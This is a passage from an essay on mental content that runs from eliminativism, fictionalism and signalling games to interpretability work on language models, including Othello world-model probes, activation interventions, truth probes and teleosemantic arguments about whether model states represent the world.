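Deflation also conflicts with a motive for eliminativism. Churchland and Rosenberg reject folk psychology because they think neuroscience describes what really happens. But if "true" is only a device for asserting things, "It is true that neurons fire" has the same standing as "It is true that Amy Schumer is funny" (an example adapted from Parent). The eliminativist can assert both sentences, or only the first, but she can't add that neuroscience matches reality in a way that talk of humour doesn't.

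Rosenberg sees this problem, so he doesn't want to rely on deflation. He proposes instead to look for whatever property explains why some theories predict well and keep improving, and he calls it "eurt" ("true" backwards). Theories that predict badly and don't improve are "eslaf" ("false" backwards). He expects neuroscience to be eurt and folk psychology to be eslaf. This lets him contrast the two theories without mentioning truth, but nobody yet knows what being eurt consists in. A natural guess is that a theory predicts well because the world is roughly as the theory describes it. If that guess is right, Rosenberg will have reintroduced truth and, with it, content. He says he would be glad to use a coherent account of truth if philosophers produced one, but it is unclear whether he could then remain an eliminativist.

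### Beliefs as a story

Fictionalists about the mind try to keep talking about beliefs without committing themselves to the existence of beliefs. Almost everyone agrees that Santa Claus wears a red suit, and nobody thinks this commits them to his existence, because they mean that he wears one according to a well-known story. Parent proposes that an eliminativist should treat "Some actions are caused by beliefs and desires" the same way, with the unspoken prefix "According to folk psychology". He recommends this as a way to talk and doesn't claim that people already mean it.

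An eliminativist who adopts the prefix can accept step 2 of the simple argument, because according to folk psychology she does believe that there are no beliefs. She rejects the move to step 3 because it drops the prefix. Similarly, if Santa wears a red suit according to the story, it doesn't follow that somebody lives at the North Pole and wears one.

The story leaves gaps. Folk psychology contains nothing about Joe Biden, so it isn't part of the story that Biden believes Trump lost. Parent fills this gap by combining the fact that Biden won with the generalisation that people who win contests normally believe they have won. Other gaps may stay open. If Miley keeps smoking, the story may not settle whether she wants to stop but can't, or could stop but doesn't really want to. Parent suggests that the eliminativist may accept this, since on the eliminativist's view there is no fact that the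 story has left out.

A more serious worry is that stories seem to need content. If nothing is about anything, how can there be a story about beliefs? Parent's answer is to treat the story as a list of sentences, *F*, and to understand sentences as mere strings of symbols. In situations where we can't manage in practice without talk of beliefs, a sentence "*p*" that uses such talk follows this rule:

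"*p*" is true if and only if *F* ⊢ "*p*"

Here ⊢ means that one can derive the string on the right from the list by formal rules, which a computer could apply without understanding anything. In all other situations the sentence keeps its ordinary reading, so the eliminativist can still say there are no beliefs and mean it. The word "true" has its deflationary sense throughout.

This version restores some of the contrast she lost. She is talking about a chemical when she asserts that it is present at a synapse, but when she asserts that Dad wants margarine because he thinks it's healthier, she is committed only to a fact about what follows from a list. Parent concedes that she still can't claim that neuroscience, or anything else she asserts, corresponds to reality in the full sense.

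He also takes seriously the complaint that mental fictionalism is parasitic on future science, since the eliminativist will need cognitive scientists to explain what is going on when people use the story. A related difficulty, which seems at least as pressing, is that an eliminativist needs to explain what ties strings to situations if the strings have no meaning. The list is useful because people apply its strings to one another at the right moments. They take "wants margarine" to fit Dad when he reaches past the butter, and then correctly expect him to buy margarine next week. The fact that the string is derivable from *F* doesn't explain why this works.

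### Signals in place of meanings

Rosenberg can't say that noises and ink marks get their meaning from people's thoughts, because on his view thoughts have no content either. He replaces meaning with signalling, which David Lewis modelled as a game in 1969. Brian Skyrms later showed, with proofs and computer simulations, how natural selection or simple learning could produce signals among creatures as simple as microorganisms.

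In the simplest version there are two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Imagine a pair of monkeys threatened half the time by a leopard and half the time by an eagle. Only the sender can see which. It can bark or cough, and the receiver, which hears the sound but doesn't see the predator, can climb a tree or hide under a bush. Climbing works against leopards and hiding works against eagles. If the receiver does the right thing, both monkeys benefit, and otherwise neither does. Their rate of success is

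½ × P(climb, given a leopard) + ½ × P(hide, given an eagle)

Suppose the sender barks at leopards and coughs at eagles, while the receiver climbs when it hears a bark and hides when it hears a cough. Both probabilities are 1, so the pair always succeeds. Lewis called this a signalling system. The pair would do equally well if both swapped the two calls, so the choice of calls is as arbitrary as the choice between "dog" and "chien".

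A receiver that ignores the signal and always climbs is right about every leopard and wrong about every eagle, which gives

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Tossing a coin would do no better on average. The pair also succeeds half the time if the sender makes the same sound for both predators, whatever the receiver does. Each monkey has four fixed strategies, which makes sixteen combinations. Two of these are signalling systems, two always fail because the receiver responds to each sound as if the sender had seen the other predator, and the other twelve succeed half the time.

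The monkeys don't need to plan any of this, because a small chance difference in behaviour can grow into a reliable system. Say the receiver happens to climb after 60 per cent of barks and 40 per cent of coughs, and hides the rest of the time. A sender that barks at a leopard then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and one that coughs at it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. For eagles the figures are reversed. If the sender tends to repeat what worked, it will bark more at leopards and cough more at eagles. The receiver then does better by climbing after barks, which in turn strengthens the sender's habit.

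Once it has, a bark carries information. It raises the probability of a leopard from ½ to 1, which is one bit:

log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1

Rosenberg insists that "information" here means only a change in probabilities. He thinks human language grew out of grunts and gestures that coordinated behaviour in this way, and that "true", "false" and the words we use to refer to things also spread because they were useful.

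There is a good case that the signals now mean something. The bark tends to occur when leopards are present, it prompts a suitable response to leopards, and this match explains why the monkeys keep barking. The sender can also make a mistake. If it barks at a shadow when an eagle is coming, the receiver climbs into danger, and it seems natural to call the bark a false alarm. Under the definition of intentionality by success, the bark is about leopards.

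But the game doesn't determine what the bark means. It could mean "There is a leopard", "There is something here that climbing will save you from", or the order "Climb!" Each reading fits everything the monkeys do. Nothing about the monkeys supports such fine distinctions, so the bark fails Rosenberg's test for content.

A richer game would leave fewer possible translations. If the receiver sometimes climbed when it heard a bark, sometimes gathered its young, and sometimes did nothing because it was already in a tree, then "leopard" would be a better translation than "climb". Adding a second animal that the receiver escapes by climbing, with its own call, would help to distinguish "leopard" from "danger that climbing protects against". Human words are used in far more varied ways, so few readings may fit all their uses. Rosenberg would reply that more than one will always remain. A believer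 in content could accept that and say that meaning can be somewhat indeterminate without being absent, just as a hill can exist without an exact edge.

If signalling is to help Rosenberg with his position, it also has to account for the sentence "Nothing has content". On his view, that sentence is a signal like a bark, only much more elaborate. He holds that selection often favours words that coordinate behaviour while misdescribing the world, and he gives colour words as an example. So even if his sentence spread among philosophers and helped them work together, that wouldn't be a reason to accept it. To give them a reason, he would have to show that his theory is eurt, and he has not yet found out what that is.

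## Finding out what a model's internal state carries and does

People can agree on what a researcher measures inside the model even if they disagree about whether the Paris activity is about Paris, or think nothing is about anything. She can test whether a property can be read from the model's internal state, whether the rest of the model uses that state, and what happens when the state doesn't match the property. Any of these tests can give a misleading positive result, so each needs a control.

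Paris is a difficult first example because nobody can list everything about it in a model's training text. In a board game, researchers know the exact position after every move. Much of the current method comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model only on the moves of Othello games and then examined its internal states.

### A model trained on lists of moves

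In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the colour of a square requires going through the whole game.

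The transcripts given to the model contain only the names of the squares played, such as F4 or C5. They don't mention colours or which discs turned over. Nothing in them indicates that B4 is next to C4, because the model receives each square's name as one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The model had eight layers, with a vector of 512 numbers for each move, and its only task was to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

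The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on championship games, and only 0.01% after training on random games. To check that the model hadn't simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible openings. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. But its predictions couldn't show whether it was keeping track of the board or using a large collection of shortcuts.

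### Reading the board off the state

Li and colleagues next trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the model's vector at the latest move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the largest sum. A non-linear probe has a small extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate across the model's layers.

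| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained model is the control. Its random weights scramble the list of moves but don't destroy it, so a probe can still recover something, such as which squares have discs on them. That is enough to beat a probe that always answers "empty", which would be wrong 47% of the time. If the probes had made as many errors on the trained model as on the untrained one, their success would have had nothing to do with what the model learned. But the non-linear probe's error rate was 25.4% on the untrained model and only 1.7% on the trained one, so its success depends at least partly on what the model learned.

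However, a non-linear probe can do some computing of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board state. One warning sign is that accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets bigger, and Li and colleagues found that bigger probes were more accurate.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

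The labels matter because the players alternate. Suppose a vector has a high score along some direction whenever the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. A high score then means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe can't turn that score into a colour, but a non-linear probe can, by taking account of whose turn it is. So the suspicion about the non-linear probe was partly right, because it did compute something, though probably little more than this translation.

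*Mine* and *yours* are also sensible categories for the task, since the rules are the same for both players. Researchers had looked for black and white because that is how people see the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such preconceptions onto a model. A researcher who probes only for "Paris" may likewise miss a state that corresponds to a category people have no word for.

An untrained model is a fairly lenient control. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with a stricter baseline, the accuracy a probe could reach from knowing only where the players had placed discs. The linear probe for black and white scores about 74%, which is below this baseline, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks colours. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reaches 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

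Later work found the same thing in other networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers have used linear probes to read the board even from a single-layer model, and the readout improves in deeper models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covers seven kinds of language model trained on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, and their internal states were highly similar once aligned by a linear mapping. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It does show that the original result wasn't peculiar to one network, but the mapping compares the models with one another, not with the board. The models could be similar because they all keep a record of the same moves.

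### Changing the state

To find out whether the Othello model's later layers used the board information, Li and colleagues altered it in the middle of a prediction. Suppose there is a white disc on E6. They adjusted the model's vector *x* in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the target board, and α is the step size. The transcript stayed the same. If later layers used the information the probe reads, the model would predict moves that were legal with a black disc on E6; otherwise, it would keep predicting moves that were legal on the real board.

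Changing one layer wasn't enough. In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe at the next layer again gave the disc's original state, probably because that layer also drew on the unaltered vectors at earlier moves. So they repeated the change at every layer from the fourth onwards.

If the altered board allowed six legal moves, the researchers compared these with the model's six most likely predictions, counting both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Altering the model's internal state reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 across 1,000 positions from legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The second result is more impressive, because the training data can't have included any of those positions.

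Changing a model's internal state can also easily produce a false positive, since any large enough change will affect what the network does. Researchers can compare the result with what happens when they leave the state alone and when they make an equally large change in a random direction. If the model starts to produce nonsense, the test has gone wrong. The Othello model instead switched to the particular moves that the altered board allowed, which is difficult to explain as damage.

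Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a probe's direction *d* to the model's vector at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

Adding the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results don't show that the model uses only one direction to keep track of a square. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on several variants of the game at once. Directions taken from a probe for one variant changed the model's predictions in another variant nearly as well as that variant's own directions did, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. So a direction that works for Paris may not be the only vehicle that carries the information.

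A model may not always rely on a state, even if intervening on that state changes its output. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up after that point, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Changing the board information still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the change. The model therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves.

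### When the state and the board disagree

An early objection to explaining aboutness by correlation was that smoke correlates with fire but can't be mistaken about it. To look for something like a mistake in the Othello model, a researcher needs cases where the probe's readout differs from the real board.

When a probe's readout doesn't match the board, the probe may have misread an accurate state. We can check this by looking at the moves the model predicts next. For example, the probe might read a white disc on E6 as black. If the model then predicts moves that are legal only if the disc is black, the state itself doesn't match the board, and it affects what the model does. If the model predicts moves that fit the real board, either the probe is wrong or the model isn't using that part of the state.

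Mismatches between the readout and the board occur even without tampering. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized probes were less accurate just after a square had changed, and again when it had stayed the same for a long time. They describe this as a delay in updating followed by forgetting. Nanda and colleagues found that their readout got worse towards the end of the game, though the model still predicted legal moves. They couldn't tell whether computing the full board was difficult for the model or unnecessary. These late mismatches are poor evidence of anything like a mistake, because the model's predictions don't reflect the errors in the readout.

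The best evidence comes from the interventions. The moves in the transcript put a white disc on E6, but after the intervention the readout is "black" and the model's predictions fit a black disc. This mismatch affects the predictions as an error should, but the researchers caused it. Someone who thinks a real error has to arise in ordinary use would want to see the model predict illegal moves in unaltered games, with a readout at the same moment that differed from the real board in just the way that would make those moves legal.

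### The whole board, or enough of it

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of test, which led them to doubt that such models learn the board in any deep sense. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model a little further on a small sample of labelled games. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that sorts games by their boards should give both the same label. Over many rounds of random labelling and training, it should also treat different boards differently.

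A model of the same general type as Li and colleagues', trained on Othello, scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained model scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training improved neither score. In four other types of network, training raised the first score and lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues think the models lump together boards that allow the same next moves. They also trained a model to output the whole board. Even when the board it produced was wrong, that board often had the same legal moves as the real one. They say the model had recovered "enough of" the board to work out which moves could come next.

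They also point out that probes can't show which of several readable properties a model uses. An intervention helps only partly, since changing the disc on E6 usually changes the set of legal moves as well. But some evidence suggests that the model uses information about individual squares. Depending on the surrounding discs, changing E6 may make one move legal in one game and rule out a different move in another. Intervening along the same direction for E6 changes the model's predictions to match in both games, which wouldn't happen if that direction represented a fixed set of legal moves.

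The two lines of work are mostly compatible. The original model's states carry nearly complete information about the squares, and later layers use it to predict legal moves. That doesn't mean the model would rely on the whole board when it learned something new, and Vafa and colleagues' models didn't. Their models were also less reliable at Othello, since their top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time. The test is worth repeating on a model that almost never predicts an illegal move.

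### Places, dates and truth in ordinary text

Researchers rarely know exactly what an internal state should contain in a model trained on ordinary text, so they have to check more carefully which property they have found. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a pattern of activity that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The activity rose in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in several languages.

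That alone would also fit activity that represents bridges or famous landmarks in general. Templeton and colleagues checked that the activity reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge, then amplified it. The model began to mention the bridge whatever the topic, and even gave it as the answer to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's. This shows that the activity affects the output, but it's much less precise than the Othello result. The test for the Paris activity should be whether changing it alters answers about museums, rivers and train times in the right way, while leaving other answers unchanged.

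Some probes detect properties that the input text doesn't state. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 and found directions for latitude and longitude and for particular historical periods. The word "Paris" doesn't contain the city's coordinates, so the model must have learned something about location from its training text.

A coordinate probe can place Paris almost correctly without any information about the city's own position, if it detects that Paris is in France and has learned roughly where France is. A researcher can check for this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data and then testing the probe on towns in that country. A probe that puts every French town in the middle of France may be detecting only the country. Even a very accurate map shows only that the coordinates can be read from the model's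 state. To show that the model uses them, she would have to shift the state for Paris eastwards and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring cities changed to match.

Truth is harder to isolate than location. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that separate simple true statements from false ones, and some of these worked on topics the probe hadn't been trained on. When they moved a model's states along such a direction, the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that earlier probes of this kind could do well on plain statements and fail on their negations.

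A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. It will then wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true, because the city and the country still match. A probe that scores well below chance on denials has almost certainly learned something like this.

A probe may have learned something that usually goes with truth instead of truth itself. Researchers can check by testing the probe on sentences where the two differ, such as negations, true sentences that people rarely write, and false ones that they often repeat. A probe that passes may still fail on another kind of sentence, since nobody has a complete list of the properties that usually go with truth. The Othello researchers faced less of this problem because they could compute the colour of every square.

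### Words a model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic look for states that a model can put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and reasoning, while the rest goes on unnoticed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into your head with the adjustments your brain makes to your posture. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their findings have anything to do with subjective experience.

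Their method starts from the output. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculate which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The effect varies from text to text, so they average it over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(middle layer)

At any point in a text, the researchers can then list the words whose directions score highest. These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" is one of the high-scoring words before it answers. When the researchers replaced the model's activity along the "spider" direction with activity along the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6".

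Over 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this, such a swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step also took effect earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, typically by about 17% of its depth. If swapping the middle step had worked only because the "spider" direction includes some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

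Another experiment closely resembles the Paris case. The researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to suit China. Because the same swap changed all three answers, the direction could not have encoded just one of them. However, across countries, months, animals and numbers, the method succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. It worked best when the original word had already scored highly.

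Gurnee and colleagues also found a case in which the model used information they could read from its internal state for some tasks but not others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" scored highly whatever they asked. When they swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about the language of the passage, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who had tried only one of these tasks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

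A poor readout can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared among the high-scoring words. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had been using information about length to break the lines, but in a form that this method didn't pick up. The method also works mainly for things that a single token can name.

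The researchers built a separate probe for the unspoken middle step to check how much of the effect their word directions accounted for. They split the probe's direction into a part made up of those word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also held the word directions fixed. Most of the probe's direction therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

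Anthropic studied its own models here, but the work had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several exchanges with one of the researchers, and some of the findings came from answering their questions. Their criticism is useful, but it isn't the same as another laboratory repeating the experiments.

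### Writing down the results without assuming aboutness

Researchers often describe these results in words that presuppose an answer to whether the model's internal states are about anything. Nanda and colleagues write about changing the Othello model's "belief state", and many researchers say they have found a world model. To compare definitions of intentionality fairly, we need to describe the results in terms that an eliminativist could also accept.

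The Othello model's internal state might be described this way. Each square has a direction along which the model's states score highly when the square holds a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe that uses these directions, along with similar ones for the opponent's discs and for empty squares, classifies squares correctly about 99% of the time. If a researcher adds one of these directions to the model's state, the model predicts the moves that would be legal if that square were different, with about one error in every ten positions. This works even when the transcript implies that the square hasn't changed.

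A predicted move is an error if the rules of Othello forbid it. An internal state can be in error only if there is a standard it should meet, and the definitions disagree about whether there is one. "Mismatch" is safer than "error" for describing a state, since it means only that the readout and the board differ.

The word "information" is safe to use if it means only that a state changes the probability of something, as the monkeys' bark changed the probability that a leopard was near. A researcher can then report that the Paris activity carries information about whether a text concerns the city, and list which of the model's answers change when she alters that activity. She should also report any cases in which the activity rises when a text names Paris, the Trojan prince, and whether the model then writes about France.

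## Judging model states by tracking, function and structure

On some definitions, a state is about whatever it corresponds to in the right way. These definitions are the easiest to apply to a machine because they don't require it to be conscious, and researchers can test much of what they do require with probes and interventions. Mendelovici denies that any such correspondence is the feature people notice in their own thoughts. Tracking theorists think it could be, but they disagree about which kind of correspondence is the right one.

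### Information and the problem of error

On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), compare two ways of defining this. For Dretske, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if, given the right background conditions, *s* makes *p* certain. Others require only that *s* makes *p* more likely:

Dretske's condition: P(*p* | *s*) = 1

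Weaker condition: P(*p* | *s*) > P(*p*)

The Othello model's states easily meet the weaker condition, since a high score along the "mine" direction for E6 makes it very likely that the disc there belongs to the player about to move. The Paris activity can meet it too. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one text in 1,000 concerns the city, and that 90 per cent of the texts that raise the activity do. The activity then carries almost ten bits of information about whether a text concerns the city:

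log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 9.8

But it also carries information about other things, such as whether the word "Eiffel" will appear soon. We could try choosing whichever of these the activity makes most probable. A model with fixed weights computes its internal states from the text and nothing else, so there is a definite set of possible texts, *T*, that raise the activity. Whenever it rises, the text is certain to belong to *T*:

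P(text belongs to *T* | activity rises) = 1

When the activity is raised, no fact about the city is more certain than that the text is in *T*, the set of texts that raise it. By this rule, the activity would be about whatever pattern of words those texts have in common, and it could never be wrong. Even if the name of the Trojan prince raised it, that wouldn't be an error, because texts about the prince would be in *T* too. The same argument applies to the Othello model, which computes its states from a list of moves. Dretske's condition strengthens the objection, since *T* meets it and the city probably doesn't.

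Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a concept can be misapplied using only causes and correlations. In his example, a mule with painted stripes can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. If zebras stopped triggering the concept, painted mules would stop too, but zebras could still trigger it if painted mules didn't. So the concept is about zebras. This test seems to imply that the Paris activity is about words rather than the city. Texts about the city raise the activity because they contain "Paris" or related words, and if those words stopped raising it, the texts would too.

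It is also odd to say that the activity correlates with Paris. Paris is always there, so the activity can't vary with its presence the way a frog's neurons can vary with the presence of a fly. Writing about Paris does come and go, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it refers to is present. An informational theory might do better with facts about Paris, such as its position, because a model's states for different cities could vary with where the cities are. The evidence would then have to come from a whole set of states, not from the Paris activity alone.

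### What training selected

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, while the noise made no difference. Teleosemantic theories use functions of this kind to explain error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolution selected because their firing carried information about edges. Some drawings make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. Neurons that fire in response to such a drawing fail to perform their function, and so they misrepresent.

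In outline, the requirement is:

*s* represents *p* if *s* carries information about *p*, the system uses *s* for that reason, and *s* persisted because it carried that information

The Othello board state seems to meet the function condition. Training kept the weights that produce the state because information about the squares helped the model predict legal moves. If a researcher then changes the state so that it no longer matches the board, the state is in error, even though she caused the mismatch, because it still has the function of tracking the board, just as a heart that a surgeon has stopped still has the function of pumping.

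The Trojan prince is no longer a problem either. Suppose training kept the Paris activity because it helped the model predict words such as "Seine" in texts about the city. If the activity also rises when the model reads about the prince in a translation of the *Iliad*, it makes "Seine" more likely where that word hardly ever comes next. This response to the prince is an error, even if it happened throughout training, because it isn't why training kept the activity.

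This still doesn't show that the activity is about the city. Its function might be to indicate that a text concerns Paris, or only that words like "Seine" are likely to come soon. The activity could be wrong under either function.

Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but will find only more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for language models the vector grounding problem. They ask whether a model's vectors can be about anything outside text, apart from how people interpret them. Connecting vectors to other vectors or to images inside the same system doesn't help, because the images would need a connection to the world too.

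They don't think it matters much that a text-trained model has only indirect contact with the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that many of our links to things depend on other people's words. The difficulty it sees is with function, because it is hard to see how a system that only takes in and produces text could have functions directed at particular things in the world.

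Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a model may perform an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, by performing its proximate function, which is to predict the next token. A heart similarly keeps an animal alive by pumping blood.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a simplified case, judges see pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Suppose one of the model's states carries information about which city is the capital of France and so helps the model give the answers judges choose. They argue that training keeps this state because of its relation to a fact about France. The model can still give false answers, since a state can have a function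 and fail to perform it. They limit the argument to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

They are more cautious about pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model only learns to predict text. People can express the fact that Paris is the capital of France in thousands of ways. A model that memorised each sentence would need far more capacity than one that kept track of the fact and worked out the likely wordings, so training should favour states that track whatever lies behind the text. The Othello model is their best example. But ordinary text lacks the fixed rules of a board game, and in their later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the argument as tentative and "most plausible in formally constrained domains".

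Goldstein and Levinstein are less hesitant. They note that genes mutate at random, whereas a training algorithm changes weights in whichever direction reduces error, but they don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics. They also suggest that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text, because some grasp of physics would help it predict the words in a physics textbook. That is plausible, but it shows only that training could have selected states that represent the world, because a good enough record of which words go together would also help with the textbook.

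### The facts, or what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies the same theory and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that pre-trained states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects the states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. On this view, the Paris activity in a pre-trained model would be about how words like "Paris" are used, while in a chatbot it would be about what people believe about the city.

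The two sides agree about how training works. Suppose training keeps a state because it leads to answers that match people's judgements, and those judgements usually match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière must assume that training has then selected the state for matching the facts, but the ICML paper's conclusion requires that assumption to be false.

A case in which the judges are wrong brings out the disagreement. Suppose they all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, when it is really Canberra. They will reward the answer "Sydney", and the training algorithm will strengthen whatever states lead to it. The algorithm receives only the judges' choices. Once we know what the judges believe, the facts about Australia make no further difference to which answers it rewards:

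P(reward | answer, beliefs, facts) = P(reward | answer, beliefs)

This is a good reason to think that training selects for agreement with beliefs. But much the same is true of a child who learns the capitals at school. She gets a tick when her answer agrees with what the teacher believes, yet nobody concludes that her thoughts are about the teacher's beliefs rather than Canberra.

A critic can reply that the child has other dealings with the world, since she lives in a town and could one day take a bus to Canberra. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. A frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry whatever anyone believes about the pebble, but a model isn't penalized for a false answer if the raters believe it too. Cojocariu concludes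 that a language model's selection history depends on human raters for its connection with the world.

The critics seem right about any single rating, but less clearly right about ratings as a whole. Judges who are supposed to reward accuracy can look things up. If they discover their mistake about Australia's capital, they will start to reward "Canberra", and in the long run training will follow the facts. This depends on the subject. A model's states could have the function of tracking the facts about capital cities, which are easy to check, but only the function of matching raters' beliefs about matters that no rater ever checks.

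Some newer systems avoid the difficulty. In their summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training includes images, movements and descriptions of tasks. If a state persists because it helps a robot arm reach a cup, its success depends on where the cup is, not on where anyone thinks it is. This doesn't resolve the difficulty for the Paris activity in a chatbot that has handled only text.

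A more practical doubt about the argument from fine-tuning is that the Paris activity probably develops during pre-training, so fine-tuning can only have kept it. Biologists distinguish traits that selection maintains from traits that survive because nothing has removed them, and the activity might be of the second kind. To test this, one could fine-tune two copies of the same model, rewarding one for accurate answers and the other only for a pleasant style. If the activity and its effects were the same in both, the rewards for accuracy wouldn't explain why it persisted.

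### Shea's two conditions

Shea's account starts from what the whole system does. A system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome across a range of circumstances and some process has stabilised its tendency to do so. As Williams explains, that process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Frogs, for example, snap at small dark things that fly past. This behaviour has persisted because such things have usually been food, so the task is to catch food, and a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

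The next step is to ask how the system manages the task. In Egan's summary of Shea's account, a state represents something only if it stands in an exploitable relation to relevant features of the environment, and the system processes the state by an algorithm that is crucial to performing the function. The relation can be either a correlation or a structural correspondence, which gives two conditions:

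*Correlation:* a state represents *p* if its correlation with *p* explains how the system performs its task function.

Under the structure criterion, a relation among states represents a relation among things if the correspondence between the two relations explains how the system performs its task function.

Either condition is sufficient by itself. Both depend on explanation, which lets Shea's account deal with *T*, the set of all lists of moves that produce a high score along the "mine" direction for E6. The score correlates perfectly with membership of *T*, but this doesn't explain why the model predicts legal moves. To explain that, we have to add that after nearly all of these lists, E6 holds a disc of the player about to move. The correlation with the disc explains the model's success, so on Shea's account the state represents the disc rather than membership of *T*.

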